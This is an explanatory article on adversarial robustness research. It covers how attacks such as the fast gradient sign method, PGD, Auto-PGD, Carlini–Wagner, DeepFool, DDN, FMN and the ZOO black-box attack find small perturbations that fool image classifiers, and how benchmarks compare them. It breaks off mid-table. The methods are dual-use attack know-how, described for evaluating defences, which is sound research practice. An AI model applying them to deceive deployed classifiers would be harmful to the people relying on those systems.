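# How adversarial perturbations are found: gradient, curvature and evolutionary search

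## What an attacker optimises and what it can observe

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Typically, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, but assigns it to a different class after someone shifts its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers have the same weakness, but researchers have mostly measured it in image classifiers, and the notation below is for images. In this literature, an attack is a procedure that takes a model and an input and searches for an adversarial perturbation.

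The search has to be deliberate because random testing is unlikely to find a rare failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching that failure. People who build defences therefore attack their own models to learn their worst-case behaviour. How an attack searches depends on the quantity the attacker optimises and how much of the model the attacker can observe.

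### Two forms of the problem

Write x for the input, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. A greyscale image of h by w pixels has d = hw, and a colour image has d = 3hw, one number for each of red, green and blue. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072. For ImageNet photographs (1,000 classes) at 299 by 299 pixels it is 268,203. Let y be the true class, δ the perturbation, and L(x + δ) a loss, a number that rises as the model's output gets worse. A fixed-budget attack tries to

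maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,

where ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of δ and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest size the attacker may use. A minimum-norm attack tries to

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ, and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* that both problems are usually intractable to solve exactly, so practical attacks return approximate answers. In *AttackBench*, a comparison of about a hundred attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) write the two forms as a single problem with competing objectives, because a more confident error requires a larger δ. An attacker can turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by bisecting on ε until the attack only just succeeds. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe a compromise between the two forms in *Towards Evaluating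 the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Because the requirement of an error is awkward to handle as a hard constraint, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the size of δ and a penalty that falls as the model approaches the error. The attacker repeats this with different weights to find the one that gives the smallest successful perturbation.

The condition x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ keeps the result a valid image. A pixel that is already fully white can only get darker, so the constraint rules out some directions of movement. If the budget limits each coordinate separately, coordinate i of x + δ may take any value from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε).

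The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any error counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t that the model should output and minimises the loss computed with t in place of y. An untargeted attack is easier in theory, since hitting any target also counts as an error. Carlini and colleagues report that in practice, targeting each wrong class in turn can beat a single untargeted run, because lowering the score of the right class is not quite the same computation as raising the score of a particular wrong one.

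### How large is a perturbation?

The ℓp norms measure size by

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is their Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change dominates, and the limit, ℓ∞, is the size of that change. By convention, ℓ0 is the number of entries that change. Studies of colour images differ on whether ℓ0 counts pixels or colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, however many of its three colour values change.

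The choice of norm can reverse which of two perturbations is larger. Suppose one perturbation changes all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget equal to eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale used in image files. Its size is 0.031 in ℓ∞, 1.74 in ℓ2, 96.4 in ℓ1 and 3,072 in ℓ0. A second perturbation changes one coordinate from 0 to 1, so its size is 1 in all four norms. The second is about 32 times as large as the first under ℓ∞, but the first is about 96 times as large as the second under ℓ1. A budget is therefore meaningful only if the norm is known, and results under different norms are not comparable.

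Some budgets are too large to be informative. Carlini and colleagues observe that an attacker with ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞ can turn any image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Carlini and Wagner use three norms because earlier work did, and say that none perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

### Two losses

A classifier computes one score z(k) for each class k (the field calls these scores logits) and outputs the class with the highest. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, p(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j). The most common loss is the cross-entropy, which is also the usual loss for training:

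CE = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σⱼ exp z(j).

The main alternative is the margin loss, the gap between the best wrong class and the right one:

M = max over k ≠ y of z(k), minus z(y).

An attacker can tell from the margin loss whether the model has made an error, because M is positive when it has. Cross-entropy has no equivalent threshold. With ten classes, the model must be correct if the true class has a probability above 0.5 and wrong if it has one below 0.1, but at 0.3 it could be either.

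Cross-entropy has a more serious weakness, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace to its gradient:

∇CE = −(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + Σ over k ≠ y of p(k) ∇z(k).

When the model is nearly certain of the true class, p(y) is close to 1 and every other p(k) is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. For example, a three-class model with scores 5, 3 and 0, the first for the true class, has a p(y) of about 0.88 and a usable gradient. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, but the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. The same rescaling makes the gradient of the margin loss 100 times longer without changing its direction, though a sufficiently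 extreme rescaling could in principle spoil the margin loss too. Croce and Hein fix this by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels the scale.

### The loss near the input

For small δ, a smooth loss is close to its second-order Taylor expansion:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient, a list of d first derivatives that give the rate at which L changes with each input coordinate. H is the input Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, which describes how g changes as the input moves. Both are derivatives with respect to the input, with the model's weights held fixed, whereas training uses derivatives with respect to the weights.

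The expansion gives a way to sort attacks by the information they use:

- First-order attacks choose δ from g and leave H out.
- Second-order attacks also use H or an approximation to it.
- Zeroth-order attacks estimate g from values of L at nearby points.
- Evolutionary search and random search need no derivatives. Evolutionary search varies candidate perturbations at random, usually a whole population of them, and keeps the better ones. Random search proposes one random change at a time and keeps it if L improves.

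The attraction of H is that it corrects the straight-line forecast that g gives. The price is its size: about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 72 billion for the ImageNet image above, so second-order attacks generally work with a part of H, or with its product with a few chosen vectors. How much the correction is worth depends on the budget, because the gradient term grows in proportion to δ and the Hessian term with its square. In one dimension, with g = 2 and H = −10, a step of 0.03 has a gradient term of 0.06 and a Hessian term of −0.0045, which one could ignore. At a step of 0.3 the terms are 0.6 and −0.45, and the straight-line forecast is badly wrong. (At that distance the higher terms, which the expansion omits, may matter as well.)

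### What the attacker can observe

An attacker who holds the model's weights has white-box access and can compute L, g and products with H exactly. Under score-based access, the attacker sends inputs and receives the model's probabilities or scores. Under hard-label access, sometimes called decision-based access, the attacker receives only the predicted class.

| Access | What the attacker obtains | Families it permits |
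|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, and so exact values of L, g and products with H | All |
| Score-based | Values of L at chosen inputs | Zeroth-order, evolutionary and random search; second-order only with an estimated H |
| Hard-label | The predicted class at chosen inputs | Evolutionary and random search on labels and distances; derivative estimates only by an indirect route |

An attacker with score-based access can compute either loss. Cross-entropy depends only on p(y), and the margin follows from the probabilities because log p(k) − log p(y) = z(k) − z(y).

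Hard-label access gives the attacker much less information. The label stays the same over whole regions of the input space, so a small test step nearly always returns the same label. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attacks that do not use the target's weights, describes how this changes the search. A score-based attack starts at or near x, where the model is right, and looks for an error within ε. A hard-label attack starts at a distant input that the model already misclassifies and moves towards x while keeping the error, which is the minimum-norm problem. The attacker can still get a continuous quantity from labels by picking a direction and using bisection to find how far along it the label changes. Ten queries narrow the range containing that distance about a thousandfold, and the attacker can then test how the distance varies with the direction.

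An attacker without the target's weights can still use exact gradients by computing them on a surrogate model that the attacker owns and has trained for the same task. This approach relies on perturbations transferring from one model to another, which they often do. Dong and colleagues treat this transfer setting as a separate level of access because it assumes the attacker has the training data and does not require the target's outputs during the search.

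White-box access includes everything available at weaker levels of access, so a white-box attack should in principle never do worse than one with less information. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attacks even where real attackers would have less access, following the old cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure when its design is public.

The families themselves are porous. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey, give the finite-difference formulas for estimating both derivatives along coordinate i, with a small step h and eᵢ the unit vector for that coordinate:

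∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

∂²L/∂xᵢ² ≈ [L(x + heᵢ) − 2L(x) + L(x − heᵢ)] / h²

An attack's family name describes its main source of information, but the families overlap. A zeroth-order attack that estimates an entry of g from two outputs can combine them with L(x) to estimate a diagonal entry of H, so it can become a second-order attack with almost no extra queries. A white-box attack can also get curvature information from gradients, because the difference between g at two nearby points is approximately H times the step between them. An evolutionary search that draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution and averages them with weights proportional to L moves, in expectation, along the gradient of a smoothed L.

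### Counting queries

In score-based and hard-label studies, a query is one input sent to the model and the output it returns. The attacker's own computation isn't counted, which suits an attack on a remote service that may charge for requests, limit them or notice an unusual number. Zheng and colleagues report the success rate along with the mean and median number of queries. All three are needed because averaging queries over only the successful attempts makes an attack that stops early on difficult inputs look better than it is.

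White-box attackers run the model on their own machines, so the resource they use is computing time. Each gradient requires a forward pass to compute the output and a backward pass to compute the derivatives. Cinà and colleagues count each pass as a query and cap every attack at 2,000 queries, or about 1,000 steps for an attack that computes one gradient per step. They cap passes rather than steps because some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings, and so use many passes per step.

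Under the white-box accounting, 2,000 queries yield 1,000 exact gradients, while under the score-based accounting they yield finite differences along 1,000 coordinates, just under a third of those needed to estimate one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. Better estimators than coordinate-by-coordinate differences exist, but white-box query counts are never directly comparable with black-box counts, where black-box means any access without the weights.

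### Counting successes

The attack success rate at budget ε is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those 90. The success rate is 50 per cent and the robust accuracy is 45 per cent. Cinà and colleagues define the success rate over all inputs, counting the ten original mistakes as successes with a perturbation of size zero, so they would report 55 per cent here. Both conventions are in use, and the gap between the two rates widens as the model's ordinary accuracy falls.

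An attack can show that an adversarial perturbation exists, but its failure doesn't show that none does, because a better search might have found one. The robust accuracy it measures is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, as *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised test of defences, makes explicit. Running several attacks tightens the bound if an input counts as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Using only the most successful single attack gives a weaker bound, because different attacks may succeed on different inputs.

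A figure at a single ε also doesn't show how results change with the budget. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack that does well at one budget may do poorly at another, and Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences can reverse as the budget grows. Both groups prefer to plot robust accuracy against ε. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and cannot rise. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run, by counting the inputs whose perturbations are larger than each ε. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate search over ε for each input. The curve is a check on the attack as well as on the model. An attack with a large enough budget must eventually succeed on every input, so a curve that levels off above zero means that something is wrong with the search.

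Cinà and colleagues rank attacks on the whole curve. They first build a best-known curve from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each input. They then score each attack from 0 to 1 by how much of the area it achieves between the model's ordinary accuracy and the best-known curve. A score of 1 means that no other attack in the comparison found smaller perturbations, though smaller ones may exist.

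## The case for following the gradient

With white-box access, an attacker can compute the exact gradient in one backward pass. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gives all 3,072 derivatives and usually takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model once. Researchers who favour first-order attacks argue that a search needs only the gradient. Even if the loss is curved, an attacker can follow the curve by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. On this view, the Hessian improves the attack too little to justify the extra computation, and random sampling ignores information the attacker already has.

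### One step

Suppose the attacker trusts the straight-line forecast and maximises gᵀδ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The sum gᵀδ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ has one term per coordinate, and the budget limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can maximise each term independently. The best δᵢ is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

δ = ε sign(g), which gives gᵀδ = ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁.

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) as a quick way to generate perturbations. The attacker then clips the result to valid pixel values. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same reasoning gives δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the fast gradient ℓ2 method.

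If every entry of g has size 0.01 for a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the sign step raises the linear term by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the loss is cross-entropy and the linear approximation is accurate, this divides the probability of the true class by 2.6, taking it from 0.9 to about 0.35. If the attacker instead picks each sign by coin toss, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero and a typical size of 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. Both perturbations change every coordinate by the same amount, but the sign step has about 55 times the effect.

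The advantage grows with the size of the image. If the gradient's entries have a fixed average magnitude, the effect of the sign step is proportional to d, while its ℓ∞ size stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial perturbations exist. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, so that many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output.

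In logistic regression, the score is a linear function of the input, so the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale digits. At ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. This ε is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits. The method is only approximate for neural networks, but at the same ε, a network with one of the stronger designs of the time misclassified 89.4 per cent of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

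The attack's success doesn't prove the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation on networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. If the explanation were strictly true, the straight line from an image to its perturbed version should stay within one region. It crossed many, and sign-method directions tended to cross more regions than random directions. The gradient can change many times along the path and still point roughly the right way, which would be enough for the attack to work. But an attacker who computes the gradient only at the start cannot correct for these changes.

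### Many steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes the correction by recomputing the gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of L at the current point.
3. Add α sign(g), where the step size α is smaller than ε.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set, by clipping each coordinate to its permitted range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

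The update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign ∇L(xₜ)), where Π is the projection. The method is called "descent" even though the attacker increases the loss L, because this is equivalent to descending −L. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient, and shortens the perturbation δ to length ε whenever it exceeds ε. The basic iterative method, an earlier attack, is the same procedure without the random start.

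Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to attack models and to defend them through adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs perturbed during training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the defended model had 87.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary images and 56.1 per cent under the one-step sign method. Seven steps of PGD reduced this to 50.0 per cent, and twenty steps to 45.8 per cent. The extra steps matter more when the defender has trained against the sign method. At large budgets, these networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that the method produces, but had no robustness to PGD.

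PGD is still in use. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as a strong first-order benchmark and runs it for 20 steps of size 0.25ε, which is in line with common practice. At that step size, a coordinate can cross the whole allowed range in eight steps.

Projection is one of several ways to keep a perturbation within the budget. In the Frank–Wolfe method, the attacker finds the point in the ball where the linear forecast is highest, which for ℓ∞ is the corner the sign method chooses, and moves part of the way towards it. Any point between two points in the ball is also in the ball, so no projection is needed. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compared this method with PGD on three types of model and two datasets, and the plain version reduced accuracy more than PGD in every case. The test was small, but it is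 a reason not to assume that PGD is the strongest attack, even among first-order methods.

### Is PGD as strong as any first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues claimed that projected gradient descent (PGD) is close to a "universal" first-order attack. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not find much better local maxima than PGD does, so a model that resists PGD should resist every other first-order attack.

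For several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball and let each run continue until the loss stopped rising. The final loss values were tightly concentrated, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They should have varied widely if the loss had a few high peaks among many low ones. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees, so the runs had not all arrived at the same place. The loss dipped along the line between two endpoints, though it stayed well above its value at a random point. These results suggest that the loss has many separate peaks of nearly equal height.

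If better peaks had been reachable from more than about 0.003 per cent of starting points, at least one of the hundred thousand runs would very probably have found one. But a 3,072-dimensional cube has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and the experiment would miss a high peak that PGD reaches from only a tiny fraction of them. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated maxima with much larger values may exist, and claim only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. The experiment also provides no evidence about attackers who use other information, such as second derivatives.

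Attacks that reach similar losses can still have different outcomes, because a slightly higher loss can turn a correct answer into an error when an image is near the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST results show this. At ε = 0.3, 100 steps of PGD left the defended model with 91.8 per cent accuracy after one run per image, and with 89.3 per cent when the attacker could keep the best of 20 runs.

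Later tests found effects of similar size. *ME-Net* (2019) attacked the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 defence with 100 steps of PGD, and more restarts lowered its accuracy from 43.8 to 41.9 per cent at one step size. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), 100 steps without restarts lowered the accuracy of a defended CIFAR-10 model only from 57.4 to 57.2 per cent. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, used 1,000 restarts and lowered it to 52.9 per cent on a subset of 1,000 images. The sampling error on that subset is about 1.6 points, so most of the fall is probably real. Restarts don't always help, though. The defence in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) lost only marginally more accuracy to 1,000 steps than to 100, and it also withstood restarts.

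All these runs use the same loss, and changing the loss can matter more than restarting. According to *WITCHcraft* (2019), the best reported white-box attack on the Mądry group's model at that time was a targeted PGD that tried each wrong class in turn. This attack is still first-order, so it is consistent with the claim that gradients are enough, but it is evidence against taking that claim to mean that one standard PGD run adequately tests a model.

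### Letting the search set its own step size

The attacker must also choose PGD's step size, α. If α is too large, the search jumps back and forth across a peak, and if it is too small, the search runs out of steps before reaching it. *ME-Net* found that smaller steps made the attack stronger on the models it tested, but the best value varies by model, and an attacker who chooses badly will overestimate the model's robustness.

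Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes the choice. The attacker sets only the number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the ℓ∞ ball, and the attack reviews it at fixed checkpoints, which for a run of 100 steps fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint the step size halves if either of two conditions holds:

- The loss rose on fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint.
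- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point it has found. Large early steps explore the ball, and smaller later steps refine the best result. The checkpoints get closer together as the run proceeds. APGD also adds momentum, mixing a quarter of the previous move into each new one. The targeted version repeats the run against several wrong classes and keeps the best result. Both versions are part of AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of attacks.

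### Looking for the smallest perturbation

The attacks so far keep δ within a fixed size limit. Minimum-norm attacks also follow the gradient, and differ in how they keep δ small while still causing an error.

**Carlini and Wagner's attack** minimises the weighted sum described earlier, with a weight c on the penalty. The first obstacle is the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can interfere with optimisers that keep a memory of past steps, because it changes the point they expect to continue from. Carlini and Wagner therefore write the perturbed image as x + δ = ½(tanh w + 1) and search over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid image. For a target class t, the attacker minimises

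‖½(tanh w + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh w + 1)),

where f = max(max over k ≠ t of z(k), minus z(t), −κ).

With κ = 0, the penalty f falls to zero as soon as class t has the highest score, after which only the size of δ matters. With a larger κ, the model must make the error with more confidence. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library, gives the untargeted form, which penalises the gap between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class.

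Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate penalties and found that perturbation sizes differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. When they aimed at the hardest target class for each MNIST image, three penalties built on the softmax probabilities succeeded less than a quarter of the time under the tanh formulation, whereas the penalty above always succeeded. They attribute these failures to the probabilities being nearly flat around an image the model classifies confidently. For one rejected penalty, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one. A value of c large enough to start the search is then about half a million times too large by the end, and the attack no longer keeps the perturbation small.

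Even with a good penalty, the attacker still has to find c. If c is too small, the image stays correctly classified, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use 20 rounds of binary search to look for the smallest c that works. Each round runs up to 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each coordinate using running averages of its past gradients. Plain gradient descent gave results of the same quality but took longer. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), another library, keeps the smallest successful perturbation from any round. The search can use 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. Most of these are a precaution, as Adam usually got within 5 per cent of its final result in the first 1,000 steps.

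The perturbations are so small that rounding pixels to whole steps on the 0-to-255 scale can undo them. Carlini and Wagner sometimes had to repair the rounded image one pixel at a time. In one extreme ImageNet case, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel was enough to change the classification.

**DeepFool** avoids the penalty weight by estimating the distance to the boundary directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier that has two classes and decides by the sign of f(x) = wᵀx + b. The shortest way to change the decision is to go straight to the line, plane or hyperplane where f is zero:

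δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

For a linear classifier f with weight vector w, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, so if the score is 3 and the weight vector has length 2, the boundary is 1.5 away. For a network, the attacker replaces w with the gradient of f at the current point, moves to where the linear approximation is zero, and repeats until the class changes. With more than two classes, the attacker computes this distance for each wrong class k, using the difference in scores z(k) − z(y) and the difference in their gradients, and moves towards the nearest boundary. Finally, the attacker lengthens the perturbation by 2 per cent to push the image across the boundary.

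Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the two-class version of DeepFool is Newton's method for finding roots. Root-finding needs only the first derivatives of f, so DeepFool is a first-order attack, although the name "Newton's method" may suggest that it uses curvature.

On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3 per cent of the length of the image, against 12 per cent for the fast gradient sign method. They were also slightly smaller than those of the L-BFGS attack, which approximates curvature, and took about a second to compute instead of more than 50. The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer, because the design of the test accounts for part of the gap with the sign method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured size in ℓ2, whereas the sign method is optimal for ℓ∞, and they gave the sign method a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of images,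 which was more than many of those images needed.

DeepFool stops at the first error it reaches, which may not be the nearest. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a successor that keeps searching after it finds an error. The attack pulls each step towards the original image and can restart from random points half as far from that image as the best adversarial example so far. The pull improved its results on an adversarially trained MNIST model.

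**DDN and FMN** keep the search at the boundary. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) works with ℓ2 and adjusts the direction and length of δ separately. At each step the attacker adds α g/‖g‖₂ to δ, which turns it towards higher loss. If the current image causes an error, the attacker reduces the allowed length by a small fraction, such as 5 per cent, and otherwise increases it by the same fraction. The attacker then rescales δ to that length and clips the image. The path crosses the boundary repeatedly, with smaller and smaller perturbations, and the attacker doesn't need to search for c. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports perturbations comparable to the best of the time in far fewer iterations.

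FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It alternates between adjusting ε and moving the perturbation δ along the normalised gradient, then projecting δ onto the ball of size ε (Pintor, 2021, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*). The search starts with δ = 0 and no limit on ε, so that the constraint doesn't interfere with early exploration (*HO-FMN*, 2024). Until the perturbed image is first misclassified, FMN sets ε from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does. After that, ε shrinks when the image is misclassified and grows when it isn't, by fractions that decrease during the run. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) treats the loss, the step-size schedule and the rule for using the gradient as interchangeable parts that an attacker can tune for each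 model.

**σ-zero** (2024) uses gradients to minimise ℓ0, the number of changed entries. This count stays constant under almost any small movement, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Carlini and Wagner had worked around this by running their ℓ2 attack repeatedly and freezing the pixels that mattered least after each run. σ-zero instead replaces the count with a smooth approximation, Σᵢ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ). With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of an entry and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09, so the gradient pushes small changes towards zero. The attack also sets every entry below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold while the image causes an error and lowering it while it doesn't.

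As *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) stresses, each of these attacks returns only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

### The attacks under one budget

Each of these attacks came with experiments in which it did well, usually under conditions its designers chose. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to compare them on equal terms. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the designers' own code, against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. One model in each group was undefended. They kept each attack's default settings as far as possible and applied the cap of 2,000 passes per image, which fixed-budget attacks had to split among ten trial values of ε.

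Cinà and colleagues call their area-based score optimality. Let ρ be the model's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, A the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the best-known curve. Then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

If ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 2, for instance, the curve for an attack that never succeeds has an area of 1.8. If the best-known curve has an area of 0.6 and another attack's curve has an area of 0.7, that attack scores (1.8 − 0.7)/(1.8 − 0.6), or 92 per cent. The figures below are averages over the models in each group.

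| Norm | Leader on CIFAR-10 | Leader on ImageNet | One-step attack on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% | not tested |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98% | 28% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% | 37.9% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% | 62.9% |

PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the penalty weight as it runs instead of restarting for each new weight. APGD was designed for a fixed perturbation budget ε, but with a simple search over ε it matches or beats attacks designed for the minimum-norm problem.

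The one-step scores come from only about 20 gradients per image, most of them used to find ε. Under ℓ∞, that is enough to get well over half of the achievable area, so the first gradient is a good guide there, but it is a much worse one under ℓ1. DeepFool was also quick but limited. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, its original code needed about 28 passes and scored 67.2 per cent in ℓ2, while DDN used its full allowance and scored 98. The best implementation of Carlini and Wagner's attack still scored 96 per cent on the same model with fewer than 1,000 steps in total, instead of the original 200,000.

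An attack's implementation could matter more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9 per cent in its original code and about 26 per cent in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, where the default was five random starts instead of one. The extra starts used up the passes before the search could reach smaller budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original code was weaker, scoring 39.1 per cent against 97 per cent for a version in another library, AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues point to the default loss, which was cross-entropy in the original and the rescaled margin loss in AdvLib. A published failure of "APGD" or "PGD" may therefore reflect a default setting rather than the limits of the method.

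Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise separate its length from the length of the step, and none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. Separating the two lengths makes sense because the gradient's length can change by orders of magnitude between the original image and the boundary, as Carlini and Wagner found, so a step proportional to g would be tiny at first and far too long later. Varying the step size makes sense because a search with a fixed step can't settle on a point more precisely than the step allows. Only a few of the leaders use momentum or Adam. These patterns come from comparing whole attacks, not from experiments that change one feature at a time. The benefit of shrinking the step may be modest, since the basic iterative method, which usually takes steps of one size, came third in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 with 94.6 per cent.

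Some of the benchmark's authors also designed σ-zero, DDN and FMN, and two of them wrote AdvLib. However, the code is public, every attack had the same pass limit, and APGD, which came from another group, led in ℓ∞, so there is no particular sign of favouritism. A more important limitation is that Cinà and colleagues built the best-known curve entirely from gradient-based attacks and left gradient-free ones for future work. A score of 98 per cent therefore shows only that an attack nearly matches the best gradient-based attacks.

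## The case for estimating the gradient from model outputs

Without the weights, an attacker can't run the backward pass that PGD and related attacks depend on. Researchers who favour zeroth-order attacks argue that the attacker can largely get around this by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs. The attacker can then use the same techniques as white-box attacks, such as sign steps, projection, momentum, and Carlini and Wagner's penalty. Because the attacker works directly on the target, success doesn't depend on perturbations transferring from a surrogate model. Estimating the gradient takes many queries, and most of the work since 2017 has tried to reduce that number.

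### One coordinate at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) replaced the exact gradient in Carlini and Wagner's attack with finite differences. Let f be the weighted sum that the attack minimises. For coordinate i, the attacker queries the model at x + heᵢ and x − heᵢ, with h = 0.0001. The finite-difference formulas given earlier use the values of f at these two points and at x to estimate the slope along that coordinate, ĝᵢ, and the curvature, ĥᵢ. Since the attacker can't see the scores z, the penalty uses log-probabilities, which differ between classes by the same amounts.

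For the 268,203 values of a 299-by-299 photograph, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. At 10 milliseconds a query, that is an hour and a half for a single step, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues therefore use coordinate descent. The attacker picks a coordinate at random, spends two queries on its derivative, updates that coordinate and picks another. (In practice the attack handles 128 coordinates at a time.) They tried two update rules:

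- ZOO-Adam keeps running averages of ĝᵢ and of its square for each coordinate, and steps by the first divided by the square root of the second.
- ZOO-Newton steps by −ηĝᵢ/ĥᵢ, where η is a step size. With η = 1, this would take the coordinate straight to the bottom of the parabola that fits the three measured values. If ĥᵢ is zero or negative, the parabola has no bottom, and the attacker steps by −ηĝᵢ instead.

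On a CIFAR-10 model, both came close to the white-box attack they imitate:

| Attack | Untargeted success | Mean ℓ2 size | Targeted success | Mean ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, white-box | 100% | 0.180 | 100% | 0.380 |
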